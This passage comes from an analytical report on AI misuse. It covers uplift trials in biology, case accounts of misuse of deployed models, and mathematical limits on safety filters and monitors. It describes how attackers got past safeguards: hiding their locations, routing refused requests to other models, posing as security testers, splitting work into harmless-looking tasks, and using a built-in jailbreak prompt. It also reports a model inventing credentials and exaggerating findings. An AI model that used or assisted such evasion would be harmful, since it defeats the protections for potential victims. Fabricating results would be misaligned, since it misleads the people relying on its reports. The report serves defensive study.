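The interval is wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. They calculate that, at the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one.

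AI appears slightly more helpful when partial progress is counted. On the core task that most people completed, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because people who are ahead at one step tend to be ahead at the next.

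Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after the trial had ended, so it is weaker evidence than one planned in advance. Still, it gives a rough answer to the dispute over whether AI helps with building a weapon or only with planning. Mid-2025 chatbots probably helped novices a little with physical work of this kind, but not nearly enough to remove the difficulty.

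The participants' own opinions fit this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, presumably because a video shows what a technique looks like. Over the eight weeks, people with chatbots came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more convinced that chatbots would have helped. The people who used chatbots most did no better on the core task for which the researchers could check this.

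### Novices at a screen

AI made a much bigger difference in a study of biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The bottom of that range is just above the top of the laboratory trial's range, but the two multipliers aren't strictly comparable because one is for accuracy on problems and the other is for success in physical tasks.

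In an on-screen test, a correct answer completes the task, so a novice can succeed by copying the model's output without understanding it. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which Zhang takes as a sign that people failed to use the models' full abilities. Most of the measured uplift may therefore be the model's own ability, reduced somewhat because a novice was relaying its answers.

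Even with a correct answer, a novice in a laboratory still lacks the tacit skill to use it. The chatbots also frequently gave wrong technical details on one core task. Participants who used them asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group but chose the right ones no more often. A novice has little way to spot such an error until the work fails days later.

The on-screen result is therefore a better guide to planning and design, and the laboratory result a better guide to building. An attacker has to do both. A fourfold gain in on-screen work may help a novice very little if nearly all novices then fail at the laboratory work. Someone who already has laboratory skills could benefit much more from it.

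### Why help for experts matters more

Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may gain more than novices from the same model. Experts know what to ask, can often tell when an answer is wrong, and can fit a good suggestion into work they already understand. This would help explain why the trial's result was so modest even though other researchers had shown AI systems speeding up trained scientists' work. It would also fit the AI-designed viruses of August 2026, which were the work of elite scientists.

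There is a reasonable case that AI instead adds less for experts, because they already know much of what a model can tell them and might learn the rest just as well from a colleague or a specialist paper. The laboratory trial can't settle the matter. Previous biology experience made no detectable difference to how much AI helped, but the researchers could check this on only one task, and nobody in the trial had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on practice. Demonstrations with trained scientists don't settle it either, unless they include a similar group working without AI.

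Even if AI raised everyone's chance of success by the same proportion, it would add more risk per attempt by helping experts than by helping novices. To use invented figures, suppose a novice has a 0.1% chance of completing a harmful project, a trained team has a 10% chance, and AI multiplies both by 1.4. The novice's chance rises by 0.04 percentage points and the team's by 4 points, so it would take a hundred novice attempts to add as much risk as one attempt by a trained team. This is why a small uplift for novices can't reassure a developer worried about capable adversaries.

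Expertise may matter less in cyber attacks, since the models in Zero Energy had no human help once a run began. An expert would probably still do better than a novice with the same model, by choosing a more valuable target, correcting the model when it got stuck and adding the stealth that Irregular found lacking.

### Time, materials and newer models

A novice who succeeded in the laboratory trial would still be a long way from a working weapon, because some things were easier in the trial than they would be for an attacker. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, so nobody had to buy anything, get past a supplier's checks or set up a laboratory. They also split the work into separate tasks, simplified some of them, and did not require participants to combine them into a complete project or hide what they were doing.

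Other conditions were harder than those an attacker would face. The participants had at most 156 hours, could not study the tasks at home and could not ask another person for help. A capable adversary could spend months or years, pay for training and recruit someone who already had the skills. Models also do better with more computing. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached AISI's computing limit, and AISI expected a higher limit to improve the results further.

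The biology results also describe models that developers have since replaced. Participants in the laboratory trial began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last weeks. Zhang's study appeared in February 2026, so its models are also older than those in use at the end of the year. A reassuring result can become outdated within months. In Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and a model released four months later never failed. Laboratory uplift may grow more slowly, because a better model doesn't improve a novice's manual skill. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and they expect results to change as people get better at using AI and developers connect it to tools that automate laboratory work.

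## Misuse seen in deployed systems

Developers and governments have begun to publish accounts of skilled people misusing commercial AI systems. Unlike trials, these accounts show what people attempted on their own initiative and how well the safeguards worked. The most detailed, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of scientists whose work with Claude could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic knows of no other private company that has published evidence of this kind.

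### Scientists who hid their countries

The users in all five cases appeared to be working scientists, most of them with state funding or in state-linked laboratories. Kaelber notes that users in all five cases hid their countries because Anthropic does not offer Claude there.

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus more harmful, which could help people develop vaccines or weapons. The applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. That combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with military ties. The platform's developer had built it to disguise users' locations and to send another company's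 model the requests that Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the network behind them, but the operator was back within days. The classifier worked as intended on the scientists' original requests, but Claude later helped edit papers from the same research, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function. The scientists may have got more help from Claude's competitors.

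In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about altering a virus in ways that could give it pandemic potential. Classifiers block such work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mainly clerical work on data analysis and study design. The research was at an early stage, although the group probably had samples of the virus. The safeguards failed the impossibility standard but may have met the robustness standard, since they made the help much less valuable. The judgment about robustness depends on Anthropic's own estimate of uplift, which had no comparison group.

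The classifiers did not block the work in the other three cases. In one, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The classifiers allowed the request because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more harmful. In the last two cases, researchers working on toxins described largely medical goals. Anthropic designed its classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these researchers were experts working on new molecules. Anthropic banned both for using Claude from unsupported regions. A scientist doing the same work in a supported region would not have broken that rule.

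Nobody outside these laboratories knows what the scientists intended. Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm, and it withheld their names and countries partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. One of the toxin researchers told Claude to keep the substances' identities vague in progress reports for a national research programme. That could indicate a weapons project, or ordinary scientific or commercial secrecy. Even a researcher's full and honest account might not settle the matter, because researchers may not know the purpose of their work. Most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

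Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases are good evidence that state-linked scientists want American models and will evade controls to get them, but much weaker evidence of a weapons programme.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic discovered the best-known case of cyber misuse in mid-September 2025, when it noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

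The attackers said they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also divided the campaign into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. According to the summary Anthropic published with the report, people were needed for perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

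Anthropic eventually detected the group because of its sustained activity. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. Its monitoring caught a capable adversary, but only after some of the intrusions had succeeded.

Many security researchers were unimpressed. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, who did not believe that attackers could get results from these models that others could not. Other critics pointed out that few of the attacks had succeeded and the group had relied on existing tools, which defenders can easily detect. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, criticised Anthropic for leaving out the technical traces that would help other organisations check whether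 the same group had attacked them. Outsiders also couldn't check the 80–90% figure. Anthropic later corrected its summary, which had given the peak speed as thousands of requests per second, to say that there were thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

A year later, two models broke into AISI's Zero Energy network without human help, which undercuts earlier doubts that a model could do this much unaided. Critics also questioned whether AI made the campaign more harmful, and that is still unresolved. The 80–90% figure measures how the group divided the work, not uplift. A well-funded state group could presumably have attacked 30 organisations without Claude. It might even have done better, because Claude sometimes invented credentials or exaggerated its findings, and the operators had to check everything it reported.

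### Attacks in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives technical traces for several cases, which partly answers Murray's criticism. It also describes a wider range of attackers. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole over 300,000 identity records from a government authority in North Africa. A Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations included two undergraduates. A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and got into at least 14. Anthropic's investigators say they can no longer infer who is behind an operation from how sophisticated it is.

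One group of attackers tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. This is modest evidence that withholding access can work, at least against this group.

The clearest attempt on critical infrastructure took place in January 2026 at a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico. According to *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, the attacker used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's models to process the collected data. The attacker showed no real knowledge of industrial equipment, but within hours of the attacker entering the office network, Claude had identified a server connected to the control systems and recognised its importance. Claude then tried to log in and failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever reached the control systems.

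Dragos concludes that the AI saved the attacker time and supplied missing expertise, but gave them no new way to attack industrial equipment. Even so, utilities have relied on few criminals understanding their systems, and AI weakens that defence. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, a notice from the water industry's security body, warns that utilities now have less time between a break-in and a possible effect on their operations.

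In November 2026, Switzerland confirmed its first attacks by AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), four of the five attacks succeeded. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded, with no major disruption reported. The attackers are unknown. The number of successful attacks is also uncertain. Two days earlier, the Swiss cyber security agency (NCSC) had reported in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* that every attack it knew of had succeeded, and it has not explained the change.

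In the same week, Italy's response team reported that AI agents had broken into many systems within a few hours. Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which temporarily took down online services. According to The Hacker News, one of the freely available agents that the Italian team named has a built-in prompt for bypassing the underlying model's safety limits, so its users do not have to find a jailbreak themselves. These accounts show attackers getting through the early stages of an attack on critical systems, but none describes lasting disruption, such as a power cut or a loss of water supply.

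### Why judging one request at a time fails

Attackers often lie about their purpose, and a safeguard that has only the request to go on can't verify what they say. Suppose one in a thousand people who ask for help scanning a network is a criminal, and they all describe the job in the same words. Even a well-trained filter must then either block 999 honest users to stop the criminal or let everyone through. In biology, a request can carry risk even when its stated purpose is true. A researcher who studies toxins to find a painkiller may produce results that are useful to someone who wants a poison.

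Hidden location causes a different problem by defeating the access controls meant to supply information missing from the text. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the requests looked like the customers' own traffic. The reseller in the biology case put more than a dozen unrelated people behind one account. A reviewer of that account's history would see a jumble of topics and could easily miss one customer's worrying project.

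Attackers also spread their work over many requests, which can hide the misuse. Anthropic describes a buyer in Russia who used Claude to obtain goods with civilian and military uses while evading trade controls. The buyer asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, each of which seemed "individually mundane". In a fraud case from the same report, a company ran more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps and talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, but any one conversation looked like ordinary role-play.

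Victims of cyber attacks have the same difficulty. Italy's response team says each action by an AI agent looks like normal traffic, so defenders have to consider where requests come from, how often they arrive and in what order. A developer can look for such patterns too, but no single developer could see everything the attacker in Mexico or the biologists' platform was doing. The attacker used models from two companies, and the platform switched to another company's model when Claude would have refused.

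Anthropic concludes that the safest way to offer advanced biological abilities is through trusted-user programmes that check accounts and institutions and retain some data. These measures address the weaknesses its cases exposed, although a company that wants to keep more customer data has a reason to stress them. They also would not establish users' intent. Identity checks could have revealed that a project belonged to a military institute, but the toxin researchers apparently were genuine scientists working on national programmes.

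### What the record leaves out

Published cases are a poor guide to how common misuse is. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online database, lists 289 reported cyber attacks since 2023 in which attackers used or probably used AI, including 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. The AI carried out attack work itself, rather than just assisting a person, in 16% of the 2025 cases and 45% of the 2026 cases. Misuse has very likely increased, but some of the rise may come from investigators looking harder and companies publishing more. The evidence for individual cases is often weak. The database classes only 146 of the 289 as confirmed, and 201 each have only one independent publisher as a source.

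The record of misuse leaves out attackers who avoid notice. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how its investigators work, leads come from detection tools, the company's enforcement team, outside partners and public sources. The people these methods catch are probably less careful than the ones they miss. Anthropic says open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user, and one criminal in its September report had left several passwords and a server address exposed. The record may therefore contain the least information about the capable adversaries who matter most.

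This makes one encouraging result hard to interpret. Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from a case in which another company tried to copy a model's abilities. The models' safeguards may have deterred attackers or sent them to weaker models, as happened in one of the biology cases. But Fable 5 was on sale for only part of the period, and skilled users may have escaped detection.

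Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. It has commercial and political reasons to present the threat as serious and its response as effective, though it did publish cases in which its classifiers let the work through. The cases it finds also depend on where it searches. A search of activity linked to adversarial states will find scientists in those states but can't show how often scientists elsewhere do similar work. Other companies' silence about biological misuse doesn't mean none took place on their systems.

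Developers can see almost none of the misuse of open-weight models. Investigators may find traces on a victim's network, but these often don't reveal which model the attacker used. *AI Hacking Incidents* does not name the model in 170 of its 289 cases. If safeguards on commercial models push attackers towards open-weight ones, developers will see less misuse even if the total stays the same.

It is harder still to show that AI caused harm that would not otherwise have happened, because a patient human attacker could have used the same openings. In *Swiss cyber chief* (Constantin, 2026), the head of the Swiss agency says that AI agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. Britain's NCSC says the recent attacks exploited old weaknesses, and Anthropic says none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique.

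AI could still cause additional harm by making attacks easy enough to try against targets that were not worth the effort before. The lone activist, who broke into at least 14 organisations, is probably the best example. This person also built a service for finding members of a political movement in tens of millions of stolen records, which would once have taken a team. Even so, nobody knows how much the activist would have managed with another model or with none. The biology cases can't yet help answer this, because Anthropic reports no weapon, release or injury in any of them.

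## What mathematical proofs rule out

When someone gets past a filter, the developer can blame that filter and hope to build a better one. Computer scientists have asked whether any filter could catch everything. Their theorems are certain only where their assumptions hold, so applying one to a real AI system means checking whether the system fits those assumptions and whether the failure the theorem guarantees would help an attacker.

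### Rules that a filter can enforce perfectly

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) worked out when a filter can stop every harmful answer without blocking any harmless ones. This is difficult, although a filter can avoid either error alone by blocking everything or blocking nothing.

A *generator*, *G*, represents the AI system. Given a prompt *u* and some random choices *r*, it always finishes and outputs a finite string of symbols, *G*(*u*, *r*). A generator is *full* if it can produce every finite string, given the right prompt and random choices. A *policy*, *B*, is the set of forbidden strings. A *guard* is a program that takes a prompt and an output and always returns a verdict, block or pass. The guard is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output, *permissive* if it passes every permitted one, and *exact* if it does both. A classifier built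 from a language model counts as a guard.

A policy is *decidable* if some algorithm can take any string and determine, correctly and in a finite time, whether the policy forbids it. Amer and colleagues' main theorem is that, for a full generator:

an exact guard exists ⇔ *B* is decidable

If an algorithm decides the policy, a guard can run it and block whatever it identifies as forbidden. Conversely, an exact guard can be used to build an algorithm that decides whether a given string *w* is forbidden. The algorithm tries prompts and random choices one after another until the generator produces *w*, which must happen eventually because the generator is full. It then gives the guard that prompt and *w*, and the guard blocks *w* exactly when *w* is forbidden.

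If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a list of exceptions could correct them all, producing the error-free guard that the theorem rules out. A sound guard for such a policy, meaning one that allows no harmful outputs, must therefore block infinitely many harmless ones.

A ban on listed phrases is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always check correctly whether a reply breaks it. If a school forbids its AI tutor to print any of 500 sentences from the answer book, a program can scan each reply for them. But a ban on programs that would ever perform a certain action, such as deleting the school's records, is undecidable. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For any program *p*, one can write a second program that first runs *p*,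 doing nothing else, and then deletes the records only if *p* stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program would delete the records could therefore also tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

The hard part is confirming that a program is safe. Anyone who runs a harmful program for long enough will see the harm, but a program that has run harmlessly for a million steps may still do harm on the next. A ban on programs that delete the records within their first million steps is decidable, because the guard can run each program for that long and watch. A small change in a rule's wording can therefore determine whether it can be enforced perfectly.

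The same theory limits auditing. If a policy forbids infinitely many strings, no algorithm can determine from the code of every possible guard whether that guard is sound, although someone may still prove that a particular guard is sound. Making random choices doesn't help a guard apply an undecidable policy correctly either, because every such guard is wrong at least half the time on some output.

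Real chatbots, however, are not full generators, because they stop at a maximum length. They therefore have a finite number of possible outputs, and every finite set is decidable, so an exact guard exists in principle, even if only as a table with a verdict for each output. That table would be too large to write out, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the units of text that models process, allows 10<sup>5000</sup> possible answers of 1,000 tokens. A more compact exact guard might exist, and the theorem neither provides one nor rules it out. For an undecidable policy, Amer and colleagues prove only that no single algorithm can build the right guard for every length limit.

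Even an exact guard enforces only the rule that someone has written down. To enforce "no help with weapons", someone must first define which strings the rule forbids, and that definition may leave out something dangerous, as can happen with the fixed lists DNA suppliers use to screen orders.

### When one answer can take many forms

Three years earlier, *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) had applied Rice's theorem, from 1953, to language models. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So if a developer forbids outputs that describe malicious programs, no algorithm can decide for every output whether it is permitted. This gives one direction of Amer and colleagues' equivalence for one class of policies.

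Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged that real computers and outputs are finite, so they added a second theorem that holds for outputs of limited length. It has two main assumptions. The first is that the model can apply any reversible transformation *g* that the user specifies, and return *g*(*x*) in place of an answer *x*. The second is that if *x* is forbidden, then *g*(*x*) is also forbidden for any user who can reverse *g*, because that user obtains the same information. Write Σ<sup>*n*</sup> for the set of all strings up to length *n*, and *P* for the permitted ones. If the filter has no information about which transformations the user can reverse, then:

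*P* = ∅ or *P* = Σ<sup>*n*</sup>

A consistent filter must forbid everything or permit everything. Suppose that some outputs are permitted and others forbidden. Some reversible transformation turns a forbidden output *y* into a permitted output *x*. When the filter receives *x*, it can't rule out that the user asked for *y* in that form. It must therefore forbid *x*, which contradicts the assumption that *x* is permitted.

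This doesn't contradict the existence of an exact guard for outputs of limited length, because Amer and colleagues treat the policy as a fixed set of strings. Here, the same string may be forbidden for a reader who can decode it and harmless for one who can't.

The second theorem is less damaging to real filters than it first appears. Under it, an output must be forbidden if it could have a hidden meaning, while a developer who accepts some risk can ask how likely that meaning is. The user also has to tell the model which transformation to apply, so a filter that reads the whole conversation has evidence that an output filter lacks. Glukhov and colleagues reply that a user can write the instructions as a program, and that predicting what a program will do is undecidable. They also note that the models of 2023 often made mistakes when following such instructions, but that limitation offers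 less protection now that models routinely write and run code.

One way to avoid the problem is to let the system return only answers approved in advance. The school could have its tutor choose from a fixed set of hints. The tutor would never give an unexpected answer, but it would be little help with a question nobody had anticipated. Someone would still need to check whether pupils could combine the hints into a full solution.

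### Filters that do less computing than the model

Undecidability concerns what an algorithm could do with unlimited time, but developers need filters that run quickly and use little compute. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) studied what such filters can miss. Other researchers often cite the paper under its earlier title, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.

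Their results depend on the cryptographic assumption that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create, but solving it takes at least a set amount of computing time, even with many processors working at once. Cryptographers have proposed several designs and generally believe that they are secure, but have not proved it.

The first theorem concerns filters that read prompts. Let *D* be a source of innocent prompts with plenty of variety. Ball and colleagues prove that there is a model *M*′ and a source *D*′ of harmful prompts such that, for every filter *F* that runs much faster than *M*′:

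Pr[*F* blocks a prompt from *D*′] ≈ Pr[*F* blocks a prompt from *D*]

If the filter passes 99% of the innocent prompts, it also passes about 99% of the harmful ones, and *M*′ gives harmful answers to those. The proof relies on the model having enough computing power to do a calculation that the filter can't. Without that calculation, the filter can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The attacker and the model don't need to share a secret.

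The theorem covers only filters that are much faster than the model. In the formal version, if the model takes about *t* steps, the filter must take far fewer than *t*<sup>ε</sup> steps, for some unspecified ε between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters that took far fewer than a million. A classifier that did a hundredth of the model's computing would take ten billion steps, so the theorem wouldn't cover it. Ball and colleagues point out that developers usually make filters much smaller than the models they protect, but the theorem doesn't establish that the usual difference in size is large enough for it to apply.

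The theorem also does not establish that any commercial model has this weakness. Ball and colleagues designed *M*′ for the proof, so that it behaves like an ordinary model on nearly all innocent prompts and differently on the special ones. They have therefore proved that no fast filter works for every possible model, but a developer needs a filter for only one. The result is more troubling for an outside inspector who must judge a model without seeing how it works, because ordinary testing would probably not reveal that the model was like *M*′. Ball and colleagues also prove versions in which the attacker and the model share a key. These cover much slower filters and are relevant to a model that someone has deliberately sabotaged.

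Filters that read a model's answers have more information than filters that read only prompts, but Ball and colleagues' second theorem shows that they can also fail, even when they do more computing than the model. For every model *M* and prompt *x*, there is another model *M*′ and a measure of harm *H*′ such that *M*′ answers harmful prompts with outputs that are harmful according to *H*′, but no efficient filter can distinguish those outputs from *M*'s answers to *x*. This is possible because measuring the harm may take far more computing than either the model or the filter can do. The measure represents an output's eventual effects in the world, such as the long-term effects of a complicated business plan.

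Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their second theorem therefore has little bearing on an answer that any competent chemist would identify as instructions for a weapon. The theorem also does not explain the misses in Anthropic's biology cases, where the classifiers had enough computing power but lacked information about the scientists' purpose.

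Both theorems cover only filters that lack access to the model's internals, meaning its parameters and the calculations it performs while producing an answer. They don't apply to safeguards that read those calculations, or to refusal training, which changes the model itself. Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering needs access to the internals and about as much computing as the model uses. Their theorems don't show that such a filter, or refusal training, would succeed where an external filter fails.

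### Behaviour that training makes rare

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) investigated whether training that makes a harmful answer very unlikely, but not impossible, protects at all against someone who can choose the prompt.

They score each sentence between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, with negative scores for bad behaviour, and treat the model as a mixture of two components:

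*P* = α*P*<sub>−</sub> + (1 − α)*P*<sub>+</sub>

*P*<sub>−</sub> behaves badly, with an average score of at most some negative number γ for any prompt, and *P*<sub>+</sub> behaves well. The weight α is the bad component's share before the user writes anything. The number β measures how easy the components are to tell apart. Each additional sentence from *P*<sub>−</sub> shifts the evidence towards *P*<sub>−</sub> over *P*<sub>+</sub> by more than β on average, on a logarithmic scale.

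If α and β are both above zero, then for any small margin ε there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences that guarantees this is:

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

In the proof, a prompt acts like evidence that updates a belief, increasing the weight of whichever component predicts it better. Over *n* sentences, the odds in favour of the bad component can grow by a factor of about *e*<sup>β*n*</sup>, which is eventually enough to overcome any starting disadvantage.

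Because the required prompt length grows only logarithmically as the bad component becomes rarer, developers gain little by making it much rarer. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, a bad component with a weight of one in a million needs a prompt of about 3.5 sentences. At one in a trillion, it needs about 6.3, so training that made the behaviour a million times rarer would require fewer than three extra sentences from the attacker. That β is realistic for the models of the time, since Wolf and colleagues estimated a range of 5 to 20 for the Llama models they studied. They also conjectured that refusal training might lower α while raising β, which would cancel some of the benefit.

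Some common defences increase the length of the prompt an attacker needs. The developer's standing instructions increase it roughly in proportion to their own length. In a conversation, each well-behaved reply strengthens the good component, so the attacker has to supply more text. Generating *k* answers and showing the user only the best adds just (log *k*)/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory serve as a safeguard. But if a handful of sentences is enough for an attack, the limit would have to be so tight that the model would be useless for most work.

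The theorem doesn't apply if α is zero, so it doesn't rule out removing a behaviour altogether. It also assumes that the bad component stays bad and distinguishable whatever the prompt. Wolf and colleagues could not extract such components from a real model, so they used separately trained models as stand-ins. Their experiments scored attitudes such as agreeableness, one sentence at a time. An attacker planning mass harm needs many correct technical answers, and a model could adopt a malicious manner while giving useless instructions. The theorem also covers only the model, not the safeguards around it. A classifier may recognise the prompt and block it, and an attacker who searches for the right prompt by trial and error may lose their account before finding it.

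### Do the proofs set a minimum error rate?

A guard can make infinitely many mistakes and still almost never be wrong, as Amer and colleagues show with a simple construction. For any probability distribution over outputs and any small number δ, some finite set of outputs accounts for more than 1 − δ of the probability. A guard that passes the permitted members of that set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden output through, and it blocks a permitted one with probability below δ. Such a guard exists for every policy, including undecidable ones, although no single algorithm can build it for every finite set.

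A filter with a low average failure rate can still allow large expected losses when attackers choose the inputs. If adversaries account for a fraction *a* of uses and succeed with probability *s*, and each success causes a loss of at least *L*, the expected loss per use is at least *a* × *s* × *L*. In a hypothetical example where one use in 100 million is an attack, half of attacks succeed and each success costs $10 billion, the filter fails on only one use in 200 million, but the expected loss is $50 per use. This calculation doesn't depend on the theorem and also applies to decidable policies. The values of *a* and *s* have to come from misuse records and red-teaming.

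Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that certain kinds of training and filtering cannot eliminate harmful outputs. The training they consider changes the probability of each answer but reduces none to zero, so harmful answers remain possible. They state that for each *q* there is a constant *c*<sub>*q*</sub> > 0 such that no filter limited to *q* queries to the model per prompt can bring the rate of harmful outputs below *c*<sub>*q*</sub>.

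As worded, this claim can't be right, because a filter that refuses every request lets no harm through. It holds if the filter must return one of *q* independent answers from the model. If each answer to a prompt is harmful with probability *p*, then all of them are harmful with probability *p*<sup>*q*</sup>, and the filter has no safe answer to return. But this minimum probability of harm shrinks quickly as *q* grows. At *p* = 10%, it is one in 10,000 for four answers and one in 10<sup>16</sup> for sixteen. Dutt and colleagues also state that the minimum for one type of filter is proportional to *d*/*m*, where *d* reflects the complexity of the harmful set and *m* is the number of queries. The filter that always refuses is a counterexample to this too.

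Another theorem by Dutt and colleagues avoids the objection by counting needless refusals as errors. It compares a filter's outputs with those of an ideal filter that removes only the harmful answers. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, the average difference stays above a fixed constant for every efficient filter without access to the model's internals. The result covers only models and harms designed to make filtering hard, and they only sketch the proof.

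In experiments by Dutt and colleagues, the rate of harmful answers fell as the filters examined more answers, then levelled off. For one small Llama model, it was 42% with one answer, 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. They used keywords to identify harm, and most of their filters also relied on surface features of the text. The levelling-off may therefore reflect the weakness of those filters and is not evidence of a limit on better ones. None of these theorems sets a minimum error rate for a commercial safeguard in ordinary use.

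### Attempts to prove that a classifier works

Undecidability doesn't prevent proofs about particular systems. Engineers have proved that one operating-system kernel meets its specification, even though no algorithm can check every program. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove a similar guarantee for classifiers that detect toxic language. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, all small by current standards.

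A classifier of this type converts a text into a long list of numbers, *x*. Its last layer calculates a score, σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where *w* and *b* are fixed by training and σ is a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1. The classifier blocks the text if the score exceeds a threshold. Kezins and colleagues took 10,000 known toxic texts, drew a box around their lists of numbers and checked whether the score exceeded the threshold everywhere in the box. Because σ always rises, they had to calculate the score only at the corner where it is lowest. If the score exceeds the threshold there, it does so everywhere in the box.

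All three classifiers failed, whether the researchers used one large box or several small ones. This was almost inevitable, because some of the toxic texts inside the boxes already scored as low as 0.002, and a box fails if it contains even one toxic text that the classifier misses. The exact check therefore added little to what ordinary testing would have found.

In a second, more informative method, Kezins and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to the toxic texts and calculated how much of it each classifier would block. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the figures were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its figure to 100%, but the reported accuracy figures imply that it also raised the number of harmless texts blocked from 6 to 59, on a test set of 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts.

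These guarantees cover only the last layer and only texts whose internal representation resembles that of the known examples. A jailbreak may work because the earlier layers convert a harmful request into numbers that look harmless, and the method can't detect that. Kezins and colleagues note that the method gives no assurance about kinds of harm missing from the examples, such as help with biological weapons.

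### Stopping actions instead of judging text

AI agents act as well as write text, so a developer can also intervene when they act. Amer and colleagues distinguish a guard, which inspects an output before anyone uses it, from a *monitor*, which observes a program while it runs and can stop it before its next action. A monitor's rule is a set of forbidden sequences of actions. An exact monitor stops a program just before it completes a forbidden sequence and never interrupts a permitted one. A proof similar to the one for guards shows that such a monitor exists exactly when the set of forbidden sequences is decidable.

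That condition is easy to meet when the rule is a list of forbidden actions, because the monitor only has to compare each action with the list. A monitor can therefore prevent harm that no guard can reliably predict. For example, no algorithm can determine from the code of every program whether it will ever delete the school's records, but a monitor can block the delete command when the program issues it.

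This kind of enforcement can be perfect only if someone specifies the harmful actions and the monitor can observe every action and stop each one in time. It fails when the harm lies in the content of an ordinary action. For example, writing a file is usually harmless, but the file might contain malicious code. If the rule forbids handing over certain text, the monitor has to judge the text first, so it faces the same limits as a guard.

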